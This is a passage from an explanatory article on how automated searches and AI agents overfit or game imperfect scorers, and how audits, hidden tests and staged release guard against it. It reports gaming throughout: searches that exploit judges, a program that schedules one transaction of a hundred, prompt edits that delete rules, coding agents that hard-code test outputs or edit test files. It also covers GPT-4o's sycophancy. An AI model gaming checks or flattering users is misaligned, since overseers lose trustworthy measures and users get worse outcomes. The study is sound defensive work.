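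The average true value peaks at three candidates. Beyond that, the score keeps rising but the true value falls, because the growing risk of an exploit outweighs the improvement among sound candidates. The averages combine two distinct outcomes. With 100 candidates, 13% of searches return rules worth about 0.83 and the other 87% return rules worth 0.20. Fresh scenarios would not reveal the problem, because the scores do not depend on chance and the same judge would give the exploit 0.98 again.

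This pattern is known as overoptimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let one large reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, stand in for human judgement. They trained other reward models to imitate it and then optimised answers against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they drew n answers and kept the best, the large model's score changed by roughly

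d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. Those models are long out of date, but the shape has turned up since. The smaller LLM judge of programs described earlier also gave rising scores while test performance declined.

Wahi quotes a limit on how far keeping the best of n independent draws can shift a distribution:

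KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL limit is 0.43 for 3 candidates, 1.40 for 10 and 3.62 for 100. With these values as d, the earlier formula, M × √(d/2), gives a limit on how much the average overestimate can grow. The judge's error in the example is either 0 or 0.78, so M is 0.78 and the growth limits are 0.36, 0.65 and 1.05. The overestimate actually grows by 0.03, 0.13 and 0.66. The growth limit for 100 candidates is useless, since no candidate is overrated by more than 0.78. The KL limit also assumes independent draws from a fixed source, so it doesn't cover a loop that keeps revising its best candidate.

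### When more search does no harm

A judge that overrates every candidate equally does no harm, because the ranking stays right. Other errors can be harmless too. Khalaf and colleagues, whose analysis Wahi summarises, describe four ways true quality can change as people choose from more answers: it can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

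The outcome in the refund example depends on whether exploits outscore the best sound candidates. If exploits scored 0.72 instead of 0.98, a search over 100 candidates would almost always find a sound one that beat them, and the winner would be worth about 0.82. If exploits scored 0.80, medium-length searches would be the most likely to select one. An exploit would win 15% of searches with 10 candidates, 23% with 30, 9% with 100 and almost none with 1,000.

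Exploits that score 0.98 always remain harmful, but they can be too rare to matter. If 0.02% of candidates were exploits, an exploit would win 2% of searches with 100 candidates and 86% of searches with 10,000. A scorer that has worked in many short searches may therefore still fail in a long one.

All these figures assume that finding one exploit doesn't make the next more likely. If the LLM that proposes candidates copies an exploit from a successful transcript, a search in which 2% of candidates were exploits at first could soon produce almost nothing but exploits. The search would then be much less likely to recover by running longer.

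### A scheduler that skipped 99 transactions in 100

Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM came across a similar defect while studying how to compare search methods (*Evolution or Illusion*, 2026). They tested three strategies for evolving programs with an LLM: OpenEvolve, which the constitution study used; EvoX, which revises its own way of selecting parents as it runs; and AdaEvolve, an adaptive variant. All three used GPT-5-mini and the same scorers. The five tasks were scheduling work on LLM servers, planning data transfers, scheduling database transactions, and two geometry problems. For each pairing of strategy and task, the researchers ran 40 independent searches of 200 iterations, which produced 8,000 proposals.

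Papers in this field often report only one search, or at most a few. Oved and colleagues used their logs to calculate the best score to expect from any number of searches, each stopped after any number of iterations. The ranking of strategies often depended on the number of searches.

| Task | Strategy | Expected score, one search | Best score, 40 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data transfers (× 10⁻³) | EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |
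| | OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| | AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |
| Transactions | EvoX | 4,255 (second) | 4,386 (third) |
| | OpenEvolve | 4,229 (third) | 4,973 (second) |
| | AdaEvolve | 4,766 (first) | 21,277 (first) |

The best way to divide a budget also varied. On the server task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 searches of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 searches of 22 iterations. On the transaction task, AdaEvolve gained nothing after about 40 iterations. These results are a good reason not to rank methods on one search. But the figure for 40 searches is the highest score among them, so one exceptional run can still decide the ranking.

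AdaEvolve's exceptional run on the transaction task exploited a gap in the scorer's checks. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time needed to finish the schedule. Each of three workloads contained 100 transactions. The scorer checked that the listed transactions formed a valid order, but not that all 100 were listed. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one transaction per workload, which cut the makespan to 46. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions from one workload. EvoX, which came last, was the only system whose best program scheduled every transaction.

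The exploit probably explains AdaEvolve's lead in single searches as well. Two of its 40 searches found the one-transaction program. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged

(40 × 4,766 − 2 × 21,277) / 38 ≈ 3,900,

which would have put AdaEvolve last. So for this task the table gives no reliable ranking, with one search or with 40. Oved and colleagues kept the scores so that others could compare them with earlier papers, and acknowledge that the ranking partly reflects how much work each program skipped.

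If 5% of searches find the exploit, the probability that at least one of ten searches finds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%, and with 40 searches it is 87%. The 5% estimate is imprecise because it rests on two cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. Over that range, the probability for ten searches runs from 6% to 84%. Oved and colleagues see an advantage in running many searches, since they can expose a faulty scorer that a few would miss. However, this works only if someone reads the winning programs.

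The fix is to check that every transaction is on the schedule. Similarly, the refund shop should divide resolved conversations by the number of scenarios it supplied, not the number a candidate finished. Otherwise, a candidate could raise its score by crashing on difficult scenarios.

### Tuning prompts in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt tuning in production. Nine of the ten test suites involved contracts and other business documents, and the tenth involved code quality. In the compliance suites, a case is usually one contract clause. The system decides whether the clause breaks a rule, quotes the offending text and explains why. The scorer compares all three with a human reviewer's answers, using an LLM judge for the explanations.

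The judge weighted certain keywords heavily. The search rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of them, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

A wrong label did more damage. The program that turned reviewers' feedback into labels looked for specific text and recorded "no violation" if it was missing, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. An agreement without its required tax clauses therefore counted as compliant. When the system correctly reported the missing clauses, the scorer counted the report as a false alarm. The search removed this supposed error by deleting the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the prompt's score but left it unable to check for those clauses.

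In an early prototype that tuned a judge's instructions, the search replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The parser could then no longer read the judge's replies and silently gave every item 3 out of 5. Because 3 was closer to the reviewers' average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search selected the placeholder. In other early runs, agents with access to stored answers scored 100% on six suites, compared with 35% to 89% without it.

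Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality judge directly, but four rounds of rewriting its guide gained nothing. Asking for the reasons before the score, instead of after it, raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 23 of 54 items (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%), though the original guide had already reached 25. A model supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, so the figures don't measure agreement with people alone.

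### The guardrails and what they missed

Wahi's system now divides the work so that no component can both propose a change and apply it. One LLM diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit and a third reviews the draft, all without access to files or tools. A separate coordinating agent runs the tests and applies approved edits. Before the review, simple mechanical checks reject any draft that

- makes more than two edits to the instructions (five if the diagnosis calls for restructuring) or adds more than one example;
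- tells the system to read files, search the web or run commands;
- breaks the prompt's format or changes the output it asks for.

The system keeps an applied edit only if the score on the tuning cases doesn't fall. It also uses isolated runs, reserved cases and canaries. The reviewer cannot overrule these checks.

Over about fifty rounds, the safeguards logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six of these undid edits that the LLM reviewer had approved but that lowered the score, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi counts all 13 as bad changes prevented, which seems too generous. Two were drafts that exceeded the one-example limit only because the drafting LLM's own instructions allowed three. Another was the placeholder incident, in which the automatic selection approved the change and a person caught it.

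The best evidence that the tuned prompts work on new cases comes from the largest suite. Tuning raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is a difference of only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. An appendix also limits held-out sets to eight cases, which is inconsistent with the 19 reported here.

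The rule for keeping edits has a more basic weakness. It relies on the same judge and labels that the search optimises for, so it would have kept both the keyword passage and the deletion of the tax rules. Wahi acknowledges other problems. The reviewer is itself an LLM judge, and the drafting LLM gets up to three attempts with access to earlier objections, so it may learn to persuade the reviewer without improving the edit. The check for forbidden instructions recognises only listed phrases. No mechanical check stops a judge from treating a stray semicolon as worse than an illegal three-year term, or from failing a correct explanation for using different words.

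The report is one author's account of systems that outsiders cannot inspect, and it covers one family of models, mostly in single runs. It shows convincingly that these failures can happen, but not how often they do. It also leaves out how much the guarded search improved the prompts, except on that one suite.

The framework that supplied the KL limit is by the same author and takes its production examples from this report, so it isn't independent evidence for them. It compares three ways to raise a score: training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. Selection can only return something the model already produces. A prompt edit affects every later conversation but is easy to undo. Training can make a rare behaviour common. Wahi declines to rank the three by risk because the danger depends on which scoring errors each one can exploit.

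Combining a tuned instruction with selection among several drafts can make an exploit much more common. Suppose the refund assistant drafts five replies and sends the one the judge scores highest. If 2% of drafts exploit the judge, about 10% of sets of five contain at least one that does. If a new instruction raises the share of such drafts to 20%, about 67% of sets contain one. Testing the instruction alone, with one draft per message, would miss most of this effect.

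### Coding agents and hidden tests

Programming makes proxy gaming easier to measure, because researchers can show an agent one set of tests and keep another hidden. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests cover one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the written specification already requires. A reference program passes both sets. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

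visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was above zero for every combination of agent and search strategy, and for Claude Code it was between 43 and 48 points under all three strategies. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Program size explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21). Searching for longer did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

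Selection by score can discard real progress. In one search, an agent that had to write a C compiler produced a working one, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a program that looked up stored outputs for the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it for its higher visible score.

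Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but a gap can also arise because the hidden tests are harder or cover something different. This is clear from their test of another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision using a different test suite. Nobody had tuned it to SpecBench's visible tests, yet it passed 97.8% of those and only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that even careful development can overfit to its tests. The result also means that a 14.5-point gap doesn't show that an agent exploited the visible tests.

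Adding combined features to the visible tests reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

An earlier study by the same four researchers, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, used different tasks and a different measure. Agents spent 100 steps improving either GPU kernels or algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. In 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimisations, the result improved on the proxy but not on the more realistic test. For kernels, the proxy was the kernel's speed in isolation and the realistic test was the speed of training a whole model. The gap between success rates on the proxy and the realistic test grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

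Some of these cases involve no exploit. A kernel can really be faster and still make no measurable difference to a training run that spends most of its time elsewhere. The later study of AIDE², described above, used a stricter definition for kernels and found lower rates.

The researchers also asked the agent to review its own work for reward hacking. When each improvement triggered a review, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on algorithms. Reviews after a random 15% of steps helped on kernels, but reviews after 10% or 20% did not. Self-review is a poor substitute for a better test because its results are so uneven.

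Sometimes changing the measurement is enough to stop an agent from improving its score without doing the task. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes a benchmark that measured a program's average running time over many repetitions. An agent could store the answer from the first run and reuse it, which lowered the average without making the calculation faster. The researchers changed the script to time only the first run.

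Hidden tests are less useful for detecting some kinds of cheating. In *EvilGenie* (2025), agents solving programming problems could copy expected answers into their code or edit the test files. Hidden tests added very little to what an LLM judge detected, and the judge did very well on clear cases. Hidden tests measure only how well a program works, so they would miss an agent that edits the test file and also submits a correct program. The SpecBench agents mostly wrote plausible code that didn't work, a failure that is much easier to detect by running the code.

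### A driving score that rewarded stopping

People can exploit a score too, especially in competitions. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has a public leaderboard where developers submit self-driving systems. The leaderboard's driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction penalty. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision multiplied the score by 0.60 if it was with another vehicle and by 0.50 if it was with a pedestrian.

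Suppose a car hits another vehicle once in every quarter of a route. If it finishes, it scores 100 × 0.60⁴ ≈ 13. If it stops halfway, it scores higher, at 50 × 0.60² = 18. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues pointed out this flaw and proposed a modified metric in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024). *PlanT 2.0* (2025) explains that the problem is worst on long routes, because a car with a constant rate of infractions can lose more from new penalties than it gains from the extra distance. The validation routes for this leaderboard averaged more than 12 kilometres and contained about 100 traffic scenarios each.

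CARLA's organisers agreed that participants had an incentive to find the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving. In version 2.1 they replaced the exponential penalty with what they call a linear one. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* still defines the driving score as route completion multiplied by a penalty.

The form of such a penalty affects whether a system that makes mistakes at a steady rate can raise its score by stopping early. Let r be the share of the route completed and k the total weight of the infractions on a full route. Subtracting infractions gives r(1 − kr), which still falls towards the end of the route if k is above 0.5. Dividing by them gives r / (1 + kr), which always rises with r. A designer can find this kind of flaw before any search by plotting the score against r. The refund shop could do the same for an assistant that ends difficult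 conversations early.

### What the defences cost

Five common defences limit how far a search can exploit a scorer, and each has a cost.

| Defence | Cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the edits per round | Large useful changes take many rounds | One short edit with a large effect, or many small ones |
| Set hard constraints | Somebody must identify each defect and write a reliable check | Defects that nobody has thought of |
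| Use several independent scorers | More judging for every conversation | Mistakes that the scorers share |
| Stay close to the starting rules | Extra runs to measure changes in behaviour, and the loss of improvements that need a large change | Exploits close to the starting rules |
| Stop early | A separate measure of the target, and the loss of later improvements | Exploits found before the search stops |

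A hard constraint is usually the best choice for a known defect, since it takes little compute to run and doesn't affect sound candidates. Even an incomplete constraint helps. If a check caught nine in ten exploits in the refund example, the share of exploits would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and the winner of 100 candidates would be worth 0.71 on average instead of 0.28. With 1,000 candidates, however, the winner would be worth only 0.29, so a search that runs ten times longer can cancel a tenfold reduction in exploits.

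A second scorer can catch defects that nobody has identified. If the search used the lower of two scores, and half the exploits fooled both scorers, the winner of 100 candidates would be worth 0.43. If every exploit fooled both, the second scorer would add cost but no protection. LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes, so an automatic check or a staff audit is more likely to be independent than another LLM. Wahi adds that scorers should see the conversations a new instruction produces, because its wording may look reasonable even when its effects are not.

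Edit limits are the easiest defence to apply, and they make each step easier for people to review, but they don't reliably limit changes in behaviour. To keep behaviour close to that of the starting rules, the shop could run every candidate on the same scenarios as the current rules and reject any that changes more than, say, 10% of decisions. That would rule out a candidate that refunds everyone, but also an improvement that corrects 15% of decisions.

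A small change can also be worse than a large one. In one of Wahi's examples, a system has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and the scorer gives one of them full marks. Raising the probability of that output from 33% to 40% changes the system by only 0.013 in KL divergence, but it increases the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.40. A change about twenty times as large that makes that output less likely reduces the overestimate to 0.15.

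Early stopping works only if the shop can see when true quality begins to fall. In the refund example, stopping after three candidates gives a true value of 0.71, compared with 0.28 after 100. The judge's score keeps rising throughout, and its scores on a checking set would rise too, so staff would have to audit some of the checking conversations. Stopping too early also lowers true quality. If the judge had no defect, stopping after three candidates would give 0.74 instead of 0.83.

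The shop could instead search for longer and have staff audit only the leading candidates, using conversations from outside the final set. Among 100 candidates there would be two exploits on average, and about a 95% chance that at least one of the top five is sound. The best sound candidate is worth about 0.83, so five audits would recover most of the value lost to exploits. These figures assume that the candidates are independent. In a search that builds on its winners, all five leaders could descend from the same exploit, so the shop should audit candidates from different branches of the search.

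## Reading the gaps and deciding whether to release

After the search, the shop in the invented example scores the winning rules in four stages: on the tuning set, on fresh scenarios from the same simulator, on real cases graded by the judge, and on the same real cases graded by staff auditors. It also scores the old rules at every stage, because the later cases may be harder or the auditors stricter, and compares the gain (the new rules' score minus the old rules' score) across stages. The stage at which the gain disappears suggests a cause.

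| What happens to the gain | Likely cause | Test to confirm it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It disappears on fresh scenarios | Selection bias, from luck or from rules fitted to details of the tuning scenarios | Rerun both sets of rules on the tuning scenarios with new random seeds. If the gain disappears there too, it was mostly luck | Score candidates on more scenarios from more families, then search again |
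| It holds on fresh scenarios but disappears in another simulator or in real use | Simulator error | Find behaviour that is common in real transcripts and rare in simulated ones. Add it to the simulator and see whether the gain disappears there | Correct or vary the simulator, then search again |
| It holds on the proxy everywhere but disappears on an independent measure | Proxy gaming or another metric error | Read the cases where the judge and the auditors disagree, then remove the suspected instruction. The judge's score should fall and the auditors' should not | Fix the judge, rescore the old rules, then search again |
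| It survives every test | A real improvement under the conditions tested | Monitor an outcome that the search never used | Release in stages |

A gain that is no longer statistically significant may still be real. If a 9-point gain on fresh scenarios becomes 4 ± 8 points in real use, the true gain could be zero or the full 9 points. The shop then needs more cases before it attributes the drop to the simulator. When two simulators disagree, either may be wrong, and only real cases can show which.

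### Finishing the refund example

For the last two stages, the shop randomly assigned 2,000 real cases, 1,000 to each set of rules.

| | Tuning set | Fresh scenarios | Real cases, judge | Real cases, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned rules | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Old rules | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Gain | +0.16 | +0.09 | +0.05 | −0.02 |

The old rules score the same on the first two sets because nobody chose them for their tuning score, so the whole 0.07 drop in the gain comes from the tuned rules' selection bias. Moving to real cases lowers the tuned rules' score by 0.05 and the old rules' score by 0.01, so the simulator overstated the gain by 0.04. The judge overrates the tuned rules by 0.08 and the old rules by 0.01, which explains the remaining 0.07 of the drop.

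The standard error of the audited difference is

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021,

which gives a 95% interval from about −0.06 to +0.02. The audit doesn't show an improvement, and it doesn't show harm either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of two points, the shop would need about 8,700 audited cases per rule. It doesn't need to settle that question, because the release criterion it wrote before the search requires a significant improvement. The old rules stay.

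The audit provides clearer evidence about the judge than about the rules. If the judge and the auditors disagree on 20% of cases under each set of rules, the 0.07 difference in overrating has a standard error of about 0.02. The shop can therefore be fairly confident that the judge favours the tuned rules, but it can't tell whether those rules are worse than the old ones.

The judge is the most urgent thing to fix, because with a better one the search might have picked a different candidate. Selection bias is less urgent. It made the gain look too large, but the tuned rules still led by 9 points on fresh scenarios. To fix the judge, staff could start with the conversations that it passed and the auditors failed. Suppose many of these contain refunds that the policy forbids, and a new instruction tells the assistant to settle quickly when a customer objects. Staff would remove the instruction,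 rerun some tuning scenarios and audit the results to check whether it caused the refunds.

### An internal score that stopped predicting the external one

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search in which a similar gap opened partway through. The search changed training recipes instead of decision rules. A recipe consisted of the data and settings for further training a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on reasoning puzzles for an NVIDIA competition.

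In each of four rounds, eight identical coding agents started from the same human-checked code. One ran it as a baseline and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. Another agent then summarised the results and looked up the competition's public leaderboard. A "meta agent" used the summary to rewrite the search policy, which told the next round's agents what to try.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score | What the search tried |
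|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 | Nothing yet: the human-written starting recipe |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Basic training settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combinations of earlier improvements |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Whatever raised the internal score, especially on equation puzzles |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Changes that might lower the internal score but raise the external one |

Equation puzzles apparently weren't limiting the model's leaderboard score, even though they looked like its weak point. In round 3, agents raised the model's internal score on these puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score rose by 0.09, but the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. When the system reduced the weight of these puzzles in training, the internal score on them fell, but the leaderboard score didn't.

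The meta agent then changed the search policy. It told agents to rebalance overrepresented kinds of puzzle, to choose between checkpoints (saved versions of the model) using a reweighted score, and to distrust any internal gain that didn't also appear on the leaderboard.

Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. But people deserve part of the credit, because they had written fixed instructions that already made the leaderboard authoritative and told the meta agent to watch the gap between the two scores. It is also unclear how much the new policy helped. The leaderboard score rose by 0.01 in round 4, while NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* warns that scores could move by a few points across repeated submissions.

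The paper calls the final 0.86 a held-out score. The agents didn't train on the leaderboard's puzzles, but the system used the leaderboard every round to decide what to try next. Because it guided the search, the leaderboard was a checking set and can't also serve as an untouched final set. Checking it a few times probably adds little bias, but even a little could account for a one-point difference.

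NVIDIA based the final ranking on a separate private leaderboard, where one team that had come second on the public leaderboard came sixth. According to A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale*, the automated system ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on the public leaderboard on June 1, 2026. The lab also stresses that the result comes from one model, one benchmark and one campaign that nobody has repeated.

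### Tests that allow repeated looks

A trial with real customers produces new results every day, and the shop will want to look at them. But an ordinary significance test assumes the results are tested only once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Testing every day and stopping at the first significant result makes a false success more likely, because each test is another chance for one to occur. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) simulated this with two equally good robot policies, checking the results after every 100 runs up to 1,200. An ordinary paired test at the 5% level declared a false improvement 16.1% of the time.

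Some tests stay valid however often people check the results. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains them as a betting game. A gambler starts with £1 and bets that the new rules are better. If they aren't, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, whatever they bet and whenever they stop. By Ville's inequality, the chance that their capital ever reaches £(1/α) in that case is at most α. For a 5% false-positive rate, the shop can stop and declare an improvement as soon as the capital reaches £20.

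Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use this update after each comparison:

new capital = old capital × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)).

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old rules' results, each between 0 and 1. The stake ξ is also between 0 and 1, and the gambler must choose it before seeing the next results. With pass-or-fail results and a stake of 0.5, the capital grows by 50% when only the new rules pass, falls by 50% when only the old rules pass, and stays the same when both pass or both fail.

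| Passed only by the new rules | Passed only by the old rules | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | £7.60 |
| 5 | 1 | £3.80 |
| 9 | 1 | £19.20 |
| 10 | 1 | £28.80 |

The shop can check after every comparison and stop at the last row. The 5% is the chance of a false success if the new rules are no better. Snyder and colleagues' main theorem incorrectly states it as the chance that the new rules are no better once the capital has reached £20. Low capital isn't evidence that the old rules are just as good, because a gambler who stakes almost nothing wins almost nothing even if the new rules are better.

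The stake affects how quickly the test finishes. In the earlier sample-size example, only the new rules were right in 10% of scenarios and only the old rules in 5%. With the best fixed stake, 1/3, the capital reaches £20 after roughly 360 scenarios on average, though an unlucky run could take more than 700. The fixed design needed 460, but part of the difference arises because the betting test checks only for improvement. With a stake of 1, the gambler would lose everything the first time only the old rules were right.

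Snyder and colleagues compared pairs of robot policies on five simulated tasks, where a fixed design would have used 2,000 runs. Their test used 1,488 runs with pass-or-fail results and 598 with partial credit for partly finished tasks. The size of the reduction depends on the number of runs in the fixed design, but partial credit clearly helped. The refund shop could also have auditors score each decision from 0 to 1, if it is willing to judge the rules by that score.

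*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a different sequential test, in which the evaluator chooses both the significance level and the maximum number of trials beforehand. The betting test requires only the level, but a maximum is still useful because a comparison between two equally good sets of rules might otherwise never end.

Testing several candidates needs a further correction. If the shop tests five against the old rules, the simplest method is to raise the threshold for each from £20 to £100. *AnyRank* (2026) calls this kind of correction inefficient and proposes a method for ranking several policies at once. In any of these tests, a candidate that the shop edits halfway through loses its capital and starts again at £1, with new cases.

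### A robot-policy loop with a promotion gate

Yu's system runs a loop in which an LLM directs other agents to retrain robot policies and test them in simulation. A new version must pass a gate to replace the current best. It passes outright only if its lead is at least 1.5 times the margin of error. A smaller lead triggers a paired retest.

Yu added the factor of 1.5 after an earlier campaign went wrong. That campaign started from a policy with a reported success rate of 55% on ten tasks, and its target was more than 70%. In round 2, a new version scored 63% and the gate, which at the time required a lead of only 8 points, promoted it. No later version beat that score in the remaining 24 completed rounds. Yu then measured the promoted version repeatedly and found a success rate of 56.5% over 1,200 runs, so later versions had been compared with a score that was high by luck.

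Yu then compared several gates in a simulation based on this campaign.

| Gate | False promotions | Chance of detecting a true 8-point gain | Average runs before deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of at least 12 points, checked once | 4.9% | 31% | 100 |
| Betting test | 0.3% | 61% | 920 |
| Mixture SPRT, another test that allows repeated looks | 0.7% | 86% | 700 |

Preventing false promotions didn't make the loop good at choosing policies. In a separate study, Yu took eight checkpoints from one training run and split the ten tasks into five for selection and five for the final comparison. Taking the last checkpoint gave a 60.0% success rate on the held-out tasks. Every method that chose by measured scores did worse, averaging between 50.0% and 54.4%. The strictest gate made almost no false promotions, at 0.001 per run, but had the lowest success rate. A gate can avoid false promotions by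 rarely promoting anything, but it then misses real improvements too.

The methods did badly partly because the best checkpoints on the selection tasks weren't the best on the held-out tasks. More runs on the selection tasks barely helped, just as more scenarios from a faulty simulator wouldn't help the refund shop. However, one training run is little evidence for always taking the last checkpoint. Yu expects the result to reverse if a policy gets worse late in training. The 60.0% also appears to come from about 100 held-out runs, so its margin of error would be nearly 10 points.

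In the same study, the betting test kept false promotions below 5% when both policies ran under the same conditions, so that anything that made a session harder affected both. When each policy had its own random advantage or disadvantage, the rate rose to between 11.8% and 50.5%, depending on the noise. If the shop ran the old rules in November and the new ones in December, Christmas returns could make the new rules look worse, even with a test that allows repeated looks. The shop should run both sets of rules at the same time and assign cases between them at random.

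Yu's loop also had a locked final evaluation that the system could read only when a campaign ended. The result was 53.9%, below the 70% target, so the loop recorded a failure. With 100 runs, the margin of error was 9.5 points, so the evaluation could show that the policy had missed the target but could not confirm an 8-point gain.

### Releasing in stages

If a candidate has passed the simulated tests, the shop can release it in the following order:

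1. Read every changed rule and test the system without it.
2. Run the new rules on live cases without acting on their output.
3. Let the new rules decide a small, random share of cases.
4. Monitor an outcome that the search never used, and increase the share if it holds up.
5. Keep the old rules ready, with written conditions for switching back.
6. Write down what will trigger a new search.

Reading the rules can reveal details copied from tuning cases or an instruction plainly meant to raise the judge's scores, but it is less useful for predicting side effects. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding agent, Claude Code, that limited final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no problem, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. After users complained, engineers removed lines from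 the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

In the second step, often called a shadow run, the new rules run on copies of real messages while customers see only the old rules' replies. The shop can count unreadable outputs, forbidden payments and decisions that differ from the old rules'. It can also check whether the assistant asks for photos about as often as it did in the simulator. A shadow run can't show how customers would respond to the new rules, so the recorded conversation stops being a test of the new assistant at the point where it would have asked a different question.

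Only real use can test those responses. Giving the new rules a small share of cases limits the damage, but the shop learns more slowly. At 400 cases a day, a 5% share provides 20 cases a day, so an audit of 1,000 takes 50 days. A 25% share would take ten days. If the new rules were 5 points worse, either trial would produce about 50 extra wrong decisions, but the larger share would produce them faster than a slow audit could catch them. The trial of 1,000 cases per rule in the refund example was this third step, and the tuned rules did not advance past it.

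A trial can miss a fault if it measures success much as the search did. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a trial with a small number of users had gone well. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and the trial used similar ratings. Users can like an answer because it flatters them, so the trial was a poor check on that reward. No launch test measured sycophancy, and the company released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

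That update changed a model's weights, but customer ratings would be just as poor a check on the refund assistant, because customers tend to like refunds. The shop should monitor the audit, refunds that staff later reverse, and cases that customers reopen within a month. Staff should also be able to stop the release over something they notice in the transcripts, even if every measure looks good.

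Switching back should be quick, and someone should test it before the release. OpenAI completed its release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. The shop only has to restore an earlier threshold, cap and paragraph, but it can't recover every refund it has already paid.

The shop can require less evidence to switch back than to declare success, because an unnecessary rollback does little harm. It could run a second betting test, this time betting that the old rules are better. If it accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm, it can switch back when the capital reaches £5. A single payment to the wrong person should end the release at once.

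The shop should also release one change at a time. Anthropic had made two other changes to Claude Code in March, each affecting different users on a different schedule. Together they looked like broad, inconsistent deterioration, and at first the company struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation.

A new search should have a stated reason. For the refund assistant, good reasons would be a new model from the LLM's provider, a change in the refund policy, a newly found defect in the judge, or an audited success rate that falls 3 points below its level at release. A new model matters because nobody has tested the tuned wording on it. Similarly, when someone retrains a policy in Yu's system, the system automatically marks the policy's measured success rate as out of date and does not rely on the policy unattended until someone measures the rate again. No real run has yet triggered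 this rule.

### After a failed final evaluation

The tuned refund rules decided 340 of their 1,000 audited cases wrongly, and staff should read those 340 to find out why. Any instruction they then write will fit those cases, so the old final set can now be used only for tuning, as the shop decided before the search. The next attempt needs cases that nobody has used, such as those from the following month.

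The same applies if staff learn only that the rules failed, because even that result can influence the next version. The final set remains unused only if the evaluation produced no result, for example because the judge was offline.

Using a new final set for each attempt prevents the rules from fitting old cases, but with repeated attempts, a candidate can still pass by luck. If five successive candidates are no better than the old rules, and each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better on its own new set, the chance that at least one passes is about 12%. The shop should therefore record every failed attempt and divide the overall chance of a false pass it will accept among the attempts it expects to make. With five attempts and an overall level of 5%, each candidate would have to pass at the 1% level.
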